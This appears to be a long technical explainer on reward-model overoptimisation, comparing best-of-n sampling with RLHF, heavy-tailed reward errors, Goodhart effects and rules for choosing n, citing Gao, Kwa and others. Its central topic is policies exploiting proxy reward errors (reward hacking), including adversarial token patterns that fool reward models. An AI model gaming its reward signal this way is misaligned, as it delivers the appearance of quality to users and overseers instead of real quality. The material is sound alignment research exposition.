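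One instruction was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n chose these answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

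The proxy score never falls as n grows, while the gold score in this example moves up and down. The gold scores follow a smooth curve when averaged over many instructions. The gold model can also be wrong, since it scores the pothole above the riddle's correct answer, the sponge.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the average gold score when distance is measured as d = √KL. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Setting the derivative or the score to zero in these formulas gives the lower rows of the table.

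| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

In both formulas, the gold score first rises and then falls below its starting value if optimisation continues. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats of divergence, which takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, so sampling would become impractical long before that. PPO has no such practical limit, because a longer run keeps adding divergence.

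Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the gold scores followed the formula's curve. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing all the data.

If the gold rewards are sub-Gaussian, Mroueh's bound limits any policy's gain to a fixed multiple of d, so the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula's predictions for longer runs were substantially worse.

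Larger proxies gave better results with both methods. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes and only β fell as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, compared with 0.655 for 8,000 different comparisons. (Guessing at random gives log 2, or 0.693.)

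When optimization started from a 6-billion-parameter policy, scores were higher throughout than with the smaller policy but rose less. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose a developer splits a run of total length d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each one. If the constants stay the same and distances add up, the final gold score is k times the score for a run of length d/k:

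d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Four stages therefore add about 1.39βd. The extra gain grows only with log k, so going from four stages to eight increases it by half. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail for very short stages.

### KL divergence compared with proxy score

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to pass it. In theory, the RLHF optimum has the highest average reward for its divergence, so best-of-n should never use less for the same reward. But PPO does not follow the series of optimal policies. Without a KL penalty, training can also change wording, format or other features that do not affect the reward, which adds to the divergence. Best-of-n changes the probabilities of responses only according to their scores. PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, compared with log n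 for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when their gold scores are plotted against their proxy scores. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. This roughly agrees with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that summaries with the same average reward were about equally good. Developers deciding how far to trust a result should therefore look at how much the proxy score has risen, whichever method they used.

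In Gao and colleagues' experiment, an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably improve the gold score. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, with about the same gold score that an unpenalised run had when it passed that point, so in this setting the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

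Their other caveats concern how far the results apply to real use. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so their errors may be correlated in a way that human and model errors are not. The experiment measures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not between annotators' choices and what people want. All published curves come from one set of instructions, although Gao and colleagues saw results that looked similar in the *WebGPT* setting. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. They also advise caution in extending the curves to more capable models, because none of the models tested could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

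### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on methods such as DPO that train without a separate reward model. These methods have no proxy score to compare, so the study used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. The formula still described how the win rate depended on d, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for response length did not prevent the decline in win rate. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

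Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

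This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, against 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger proxies.

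The proposed rule comes from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about the others, so the best a policy can do is to find the highest of these 2pM rewards. Together with the limit from the KL divergence, this gives

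gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The bound also suggests that developers should let the permitted divergence grow with log M. Divergence beyond that brings no further guaranteed benefit and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors.

The model leaves out much of what makes reward models useful. A real reward model can judge a new response by its resemblance to others, but this model represents all such generalisation with p. The bound also levels off but never falls, so it doesn't explain why the gold score declines. If a proxy's gold score was still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded peak is too low.

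Aouad and colleagues also replaced best-of-n with the tilted distribution and found nearly the same fit. They reweighted the same 8,192 sampled responses without training a policy, so the comparison covers only the two ideal targets. The agreement is some evidence that these targets respond similarly to the amount of data, but it is not evidence about the extra divergence that PPO produced in the 2022 experiment. As of September 2026, they list policy training and human preferences among the tests still to be done.

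### Does training add new abilities?

In theory, reinforcement learning and best-of-n only reweight responses the reference model can already produce, but a training run might reach responses that no practical number of samples would include. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. With a perfect checker, the success rate of best-of-k is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If training only shifts probability towards solutions the original model already finds, the original model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as k grows.

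With enough samples, the original model can even overtake the trained model. Suppose the original solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Over several hundred attempts at each problem, the original will probably solve both at least once, while the trained model will solve only the first.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
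| Average success with 1 attempt | 2% | 45% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 99.4% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models matched or beat them with many attempts. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made models more efficient at finding solutions without extending the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

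One objection is that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Many of these studies use AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model they studied kept its advantage at large k.

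Others argued that the training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems where the original model was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

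These results are compatible. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so any trained policy is strictly a reweighting of the original model. Similarly, 256 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 1%. *ProRL* suggests that training can make a solution common even when the original model would almost never write it, if training is long, the tasks are varied, and partial successes lead towards the full solution. The short runs that Yue and colleagues examined mostly didn't have this effect.

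None of this evidence concerns learned reward models. A program that checks answers makes few mistakes, so a rare response with a high score is normally a real success. When the score comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons, the high score may equally be a mistake. Nobody has shown that the findings about pass@k carry over to these models.

### The cost of each method

The costs are easiest to compare in units of one response, generated and scored. Best-of-n uses n − 1 more units per query than a trained model. If a training run costs T units, the total costs are equal after

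T / (n − 1)

queries. PPO in *AlpacaFarm* ran for 390 steps of 512 responses each, or 199,680 responses. Each costs more than one unit, because training also has to run the reference model and the value function and update the weights. If we assume five units per response, T is 998,400. A shorter run may be enough, since performance usually peaked early. The best PPO model trained on simulated preferences came from step 40, which brings T down to 102,400.

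| n | Break-even after 390 steps | Break-even after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 332,800 queries | 34,133 queries |
| 16 | 66,560 | 6,827 |
| 64 | 15,848 | 1,625 |
| 1,024 | 976 | 100 |

A popular service exceeds any of these numbers within hours, but a research project that tests a reward model on 805 instructions at n = 16 may never reach them.

The calculation counts only one successful training run. If a developer needs ten runs to find good settings, the break-even point comes ten times later, and the count restarts whenever the reward model changes. The calculation also assumes that the trained model and best-of-n give equally good answers, which neither *WebGPT* nor *AlpacaFarm* found at the settings they tested. Where the trained model is worse, the extra samples in best-of-n produce better answers, so there is no break-even point.

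The computation used for extra samples could also be used to run a larger model. *WebGPT* found that some sampling was usually worthwhile, but not too much. The efficient combinations were 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from one with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning also gave some benefit when little computation was available per answer, because it needs only one sample.

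### Best-of-n in 2025 and 2026

Because best-of-n generates several answers to each query, it makes most sense when queries are few or each answer is valuable. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, using the equivalent of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model. Anthropic said the released version did not offer this kind of parallel sampling.

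Selection is also a common way to produce training data. For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from a partly trained version and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples for the next round of supervised training.

Researchers also use best-of-n to test reward models, as Aouad and colleagues did in 2026. Best-of-n has no training settings to tune, and a new reward model only has to rescore the same responses.

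## What an inaccurate reward model does to each method

A reward model's score is only a proxy for quality, and any search for high scores also finds responses whose scores are too high. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. This fall is not inevitable, because some kinds of error only slow improvement, while others can cancel all of it. The same error can also affect best-of-n and reinforcement learning very differently.

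### Independent noise

The simplest model treats the proxy reward r as the true reward v plus an error e:

r(y) = v(y) + e(y).

Suppose that, across the reference model's responses to a prompt, v and e are independent and follow normal distributions with variances s_v² and s_e². The error averages zero, and the average reward is μ. A response with a high score is then probably both better and luckier than average. The average true reward of responses with score r is

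E[v | r] = μ + ρ · (r − μ), where ρ = s_v² / (s_v² + s_e²).

Best-of-n and the RLHF optimum both treat responses with equal scores alike, so neither changes the mix of good and bad responses at any given score. The formula therefore still holds after selection or training, and averaging it over the new policy gives

true gain = ρ × proxy gain.

If the error varies as much as the true reward, half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. Best-of-64 then raises the proxy reward by 3.31 and the true reward by 1.66, in units of s_v. Best-of-13 with a perfect reward model would do about as well, so this kind of noise wastes samples, but it never lowers the true reward.

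In RLHF, the tilted distribution reweights quality and error separately, because exp((v + e)/β) equals exp(v/β) · exp(e/β). If the two are independent, reweighting e has no effect on v, so at a given β the optimum has exactly the same true reward as with a perfect reward model. This holds for any independent error for which the average of exp(e/β) is finite. The noise only increases the KL divergence, which rises from s_v²/(2β²) to (s_v² + s_e²)/(2β²) when v and e are normally distributed.

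### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

That average is infinite if very large errors are too common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty gives no protection when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

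The proof constructs a bad policy. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses score at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is about

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(r > t) ).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(r > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

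For example, suppose that the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and let c be 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives responses scoring above t a probability of 1% instead of one in a billion. This adds about 15 to the average score at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it still adds about 15, but at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The second policy behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time, so its answers are hardly any better on average. This method is much less efficient when scores are normally distributed. Raising the probability of scores more than ten standard deviations above the mean to 10% increases the average score by about one standard deviation at a divergence of 5 nats, while ordinary tilting achieves the same increase at 0.5 nats.

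If the tail is heavy, Z is infinite at every β and the RLHF objective has no maximum. A real language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so an optimum exists, but it may depend on a few extreme scores. Suppose that scores are accurate and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that one response in a million is of average quality but has a score 30 points above the mean.

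| Policy | Probability of the faulty response | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 5 | 0.04% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| RLHF, β = 3 | 2.0% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| RLHF, β = 2 | 74% | 22.4 | 0.13 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | almost 100% | 30.0 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.0004% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.006% | 2.35 | 2.34 |

No value of β gets much benefit from the accurate scores, because a β small enough to make good responses noticeably more likely raises the probability of the faulty one far more. The fault barely affects best-of-n, which can make a response at most n times as likely.

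Kwa and colleagues point out that their low-divergence policies are only one family with high proxy reward, and that training may not produce them. They think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once a policy occasionally exploits the reward model, it can gain more proxy reward by making the exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

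Bounding the reward removes the problem, since a bounded distribution has no heavy tail. However, clipping the scores can misrepresent the goal. A stock-trading system can make rare large gains and losses, and a clipped reward would not reflect their full size.

One can also replace the penalty, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose. They use the Rényi divergence,

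D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_ref[ (π/π_ref)^α ], with α > 1,

which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Raising the probability ratio to the power α makes large increases expensive. In the example with 1/t³, D₂ is about 11.5 nats at t = 1,000 and 18.4 nats at t = 1,000,000, so the divergence now grows as the policy becomes more extreme. They prove that a limit on D_α also limits the average proxy reward, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

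To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on a small reward model's scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. Under a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty with α between 2 and 10, they rose and levelled off. However, all runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, so the penalties with higher α were also stronger. A larger β might have made the KL penalty work better. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it would have had no effect on best-of-n.

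### Heavy tails and best-of-n

In best-of-n, a large enough overestimate by the reward model puts a response at the top of the ranking, but any further increase in the error has no effect. Zhang and colleagues describe the tails of a score distribution by a parameter θ, where the probability of a score beyond t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, and tails are heavy if θ is below 1. They show that the proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Between n = 64 and n = 4,096, this bound quadruples for θ = 0.5 but rises by only about 40% for θ = 2. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but their bound limits only the proxy reward, and the gain in true reward can still disappear.

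Kwa and colleagues study a similar rule, which draws at random from all responses that score above a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward. Under these assumptions, they prove that the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high score almost always comes from a huge error, which is no more likely on a good response than on a bad one.

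A simplified case shows the same pattern for best-of-n. Suppose that the reward model scores 1% of responses far too high, regardless of their quality, and that these errors vary so much in size that quality has no influence on which overrated response scores highest. The other scores are accurate and normally distributed. Best-of-n then makes a real gain only if none of the n samples is overrated, which has probability 0.99ⁿ.

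| n | Chance that no sample is faulty | True gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 8% | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00 |

The true gain from best-of-n selection peaks at about 1.53, near n = 22. In the RLHF optimum, the faulty responses dominate at any β small enough to separate the accurate ones. Best-of-n with a moderate n is therefore the better choice in this example, but a very large n is as useless as a very small β.

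### Evidence from real reward models

Whether these results matter in practice depends on the tails of real reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, a smaller reward model's scores also looked roughly normal, while Starling's results were ambiguous.

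They then searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A heavy tail would allow the opposite, a large gain in reward for little divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out worse cases. A later attack, TOMPA, found nonsensical token patterns that another reward model scored abnormally highly. When Zhang and colleagues trained on that attack with a KL penalty, they observed heavier tails, and outside scores fell.

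If ordinary reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed noise doesn't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on very long answers, which people may dislike. The average true reward at a given score, E[v | r], then falls at high scores, so a policy that moves probability to those scores gets worse.

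An error can also depend on quality even if it averages zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but responses with a true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, and they make up a growing share of those that pass as it rises. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the average true reward would grow without limit.

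### Is best-of-n optimal?

A large n can be harmful under all these kinds of error except light-tailed independent noise. Two theoretical papers disagree about how good best-of-n is with a well-chosen n.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model by its average squared error on the reference model's responses, ε² = E_ref[(r − v)²]. It judges a selection method by how far its average true reward falls below that of a good comparison policy, π_c. The difficulty of matching π_c depends on its coverage C, which is the average of π_c/π_ref over responses drawn from π_c. In the toy case, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 has C = 2.4, and the policy that always returns D has C = 10.

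Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards on a scale of about 1, their bound on the shortfall of best-of-n is

C/n + √n · ε.

The first term covers the risk that none of the n samples is as good as a response from π_c. The second covers errors in the scores. Because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, the average squared error on the responses it selects is at most n · ε², and the average error is at most √n · ε. The best compromise is n = (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of about C^(1/3) · ε^(2/3).

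The theoretical optimum is about √C · ε. With C near 1 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues show that for every n there is some problem on which best-of-n does that badly, so the gap is real. The gap nearly disappears if C is replaced by the largest value of π_c/π_ref for any response, but that value can be enormous for a language model.

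Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to both measures. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the selected response. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons, so they never observe a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block instead measure ε_pw, the share of pairs of reference responses that the reward model ranks wrongly, with disagreements over ties counted as half. If a reward model swaps C and D in the toy case and is otherwise right, ε_pw is 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 4%. Sriraman and Block judge a method by its win rate against the reference model under the true reward.

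Their bound for best-of-n is, again without constants and logarithms,

n · ε_pw + E_n(π_c ‖ π_ref),

where E_M adds up the probability that π_c gives to responses beyond M times their probability under π_ref. They also prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can do better than the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M in the worst case. Best-of-n with the right n therefore matches the optimum up to a logarithmic factor.

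| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward model | Average squared error | Share of pairs ranked wrongly |
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate under the true reward |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall well short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Proposed rule for large samples | χ²-regularised selection | Random choice from the top 1/M |

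The theorems are compatible. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is worth 100, that all others are worth between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores the valuable one as 0 and the others correctly. Missing the valuable response greatly lowers the average reward, and the reward model's mean squared error is about 10. But the model ranks at most 0.2% of pairs wrongly, and missing the response hardly affects the win rate. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, best-of-n does badly on problems with rare responses and large differences in reward, and these differences have little effect on a win rate.

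If the true reward is either 0 or 1, the win rate is 0.5 plus half the gain in average reward, so both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. When quality is graded, a developer has to decide whether the size of a win matters or only how often wins occur. The results also describe the worst case for a given error, which may be far from typical. Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better answers than χ²-regularised selection or needed fewer samples.

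According to both papers, increasing n indefinitely is a mistake. The harm from reward model errors grows with √n in one paper's bound and with n in the other's.

### Choosing n

The reward model's own scores can't be used to choose the best n, because the average score of the selected answer rises with n whether or not the answers improve. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this on GSM8K with three language models and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. With 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 problems, the average score kept rising with n, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Huang and colleagues found the same decline on GSM8K with an OpenAssistant reward model. A general reward model may be inaccurate on mathematics, so these results don't show where the peak would be for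 a specialised one.

Finding the peak requires a measure of true quality. Schweisthal and colleagues assume that the developer has a log of prompts, each with one response from the reference model and a real outcome, such as whether a user's task succeeded. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by about n · Q_x^(n−1), so the developer can estimate the average outcome under best-of-n, without deploying it, by weighting each logged outcome by this factor. The developer can estimate Q_x by drawing more responses to the same prompt, even if the model's provider doesn't reveal the probabilities of responses.

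Weighting alone becomes unreliable as n grows. At n = 64, a logged response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.08, and one at the 99th has a weight of 34. A thousand logged outcomes then contain about as much information as 31 direct observations of best-of-64. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore add a model that predicts outcomes. They average its predictions for the responses that best-of-n would select, then use the weighted logged outcomes only to correct the model's errors. The same extra samples can be used for every n.

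They propose two rules for choosing n:

- **Value maximisation** picks the n with the highest estimated outcome.
- **Safe improvement** picks the n with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample, and returns to n = 1 if no bound is positive.

The confidence bounds hold for all candidate values of n at once, which matters because picking the n with the best estimate tends to favor one whose estimate is too high by chance. With enough data, the safe rule is very unlikely to choose an n that makes answers worse. But it picks one n for all prompts, and the best n may vary between prompts.

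### Other ways to limit the damage

In best-of-n, the same number controls how many responses the system examines and how strongly it trusts the scores. Other rules separate the two. Huang and colleagues use the χ² penalty instead of the KL penalty. With their scaling of β, its optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{ (r(y) − λ)/β, 0 },

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They sample from this policy without training:

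1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the λ for which the average of max{ (r − λ)/β, 0 } is 1.
2. Draw new responses one at a time, and accept each with probability equal to its own factor divided by the largest possible factor.
3. Return the first accepted response, or a fresh draw if N attempts all fail.

In the toy case with β = 1, λ is 0 and each response's factor equals its reward. The procedure never accepts A, accepts B a third of the time, accepts C two-thirds of the time, and always accepts D. The resulting probabilities are 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Drawing more samples brings the output closer to this policy but doesn't make the policy favor high-reward responses more strongly.

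The factor grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. In the earlier example with one faulty response in a million, the χ² rule at β = 1 returns that response 0.003% of the time, and the KL-regularised optimum returns it almost always. There is also a general link to squared error. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|r − v| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · ε,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref. A policy with a small χ² therefore cannot concentrate on errors that are rare under π_ref. With the right β, Huang and colleagues prove that their rule reaches the optimal shortfall of about √C · ε. Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, or tuning it on real outcomes.

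Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which draws N responses and returns a random one from the N/M highest-scoring, for instance one of the best ten out of 640 for M = 64. As N grows, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to the top 1/M of its responses by score, so extra samples don't increase the reliance on extreme scores. They also construct problems in which the χ² rule, even at its best β, loses many times more win rate than theirs because the χ² rule depends on how far apart the scores are. Their rule still needs a good choice of M.

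Soft best-of-n also has a separate setting, β, that controls how strongly the scores affect which response it selects. But as n grows, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, so it becomes vulnerable to extreme scores in the same way.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the rule to each prompt. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of responses within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.25, only 0.01% of responses come within 0.1 of the maximum, but with κ = 4, 56% do. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but it is unrelated to the unbounded errors that Kwa and colleagues study. A small κ leads to nearly exponential weights, as in soft best-of-n, and a large κ leads to nearly linear weights, as in the χ² rule.

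The reasoning is that high scores deserve more trust when they are rare, and that selecting aggressively among many near-maximal scores mostly exploits the reward model's errors. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, because the method uses only proxy scores, it cannot distinguish an easy prompt, where most answers are excellent, from one where the reward model overrates most of them.

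All these rules leave the reward model unchanged. An ensemble combines several reward models to try to improve accuracy. Hsu and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who use one to reduce noise from annotation. In the Gaussian model, if error and true reward have equal variance, a single reward model achieves 71% of the true gain available at a given n. Averaging five with independent errors raises this to 91%. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, averaging five achieves only 79%, and adding more models cannot raise the figure above 82%. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, so every model in a large ensemble may give a bad answer a high score.

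### Does reinforcement learning exploit errors more than selection?

Some defenders of RLHF argue that, at equal proxy reward, there is no particular reason to expect reinforcement learning to exploit a flawed reward model more than selection does. The argument has four steps:

1. Both methods change a response's probability according to its proxy score alone.
2. Responses with the same score therefore keep the mix of true quality that they had under the reference model.
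3. The true reward of either method then depends only on how it spreads probability over the scores.
4. At equal average proxy reward, neither way of spreading it is worse in general. Which one is worse depends on how scores relate to quality.

The first three steps are correct for the ideal policies. The fourth is also correct, but it doesn't imply that the two methods are equally safe. In the toy case, best-of-4 and the RLHF optimum at β = 1 have almost the same proxy reward. Suppose the reward model overrates one response, whose true reward is 0.

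| Overrated response | True reward of best-of-4 | True reward of RLHF, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| C | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| D | 1.05 | 0.80 |

RLHF does better if the error affects the second-best score and worse if it affects the best score, because RLHF returns D more often and C less often.

The same holds for normally distributed scores, where RLHF spreads its probability more widely than best-of-n does. If E[v | r] is a straight line, the spread makes no difference. If it curves downwards at high scores, RLHF loses more. For example, with E[v | r] = r − 0.2r², best-of-64 has a true reward about 0.16 higher than the RLHF optimum with the same proxy reward. If it curves upwards, RLHF does better. A downward curve seems the greater danger, since reward models are trained on few exceptionally high-scoring responses and are probably least accurate there.

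The argument also overlooks differences between prompts. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 on each of two prompts, and the reward model is perfect on the first but adds noise with a variance of 3 on the second. RLHF changes the policy more on the noisy prompt because the scores there vary more. When both methods reach the same average proxy reward, best-of-n increases the true reward by 25% more than RLHF does. If the noise instead affects a prompt whose scores vary little, RLHF can produce the larger true gain.

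A common objection is that reinforcement learning can reach responses that no feasible n would find, and this is correct when rare responses have extreme scores. In the example with one faulty response in a million, RLHF at β = 2 returns it 74% of the time, while best-of-n would need more than a million samples to do the same. That RLHF policy also has a much higher proxy reward, so the comparison is not at equal reward. But the problem already appears at β = 3, where RLHF has a proxy gain of 0.94, less than that of best-of-4, and a true gain of 0.33, against 1.03 for best-of-4. Actual training would be unlikely to find a single isolated response of this kind, but it could find a class of them if milder versions also scored well and led towards the extreme ones.

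The other objection is that the methods differ in KL divergence at equal proxy reward. For the ideal policies, this difference favours RLHF. But in real training runs, PPO moves much further from the initial policy than best-of-n does, partly through changes that do not raise the score, so the first step of the argument fails. For example, if two equally likely responses have the same score but true rewards of 1 and 3, an ideal policy keeps them equally likely, for an average true reward of 2. A training run that drifts until one response is nine times as likely as the other has an average of 1.2 or 2.8, depending on which response became more likely, while the proxy reward stays the same.

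The KL divergence therefore doesn't measure harm, but a value far above the ideal is a reason to check the responses. The comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for PPO at equal proxy reward. However, they used summaries and ordinary instructions, so they are weak evidence about reward models with rare but extreme errors.
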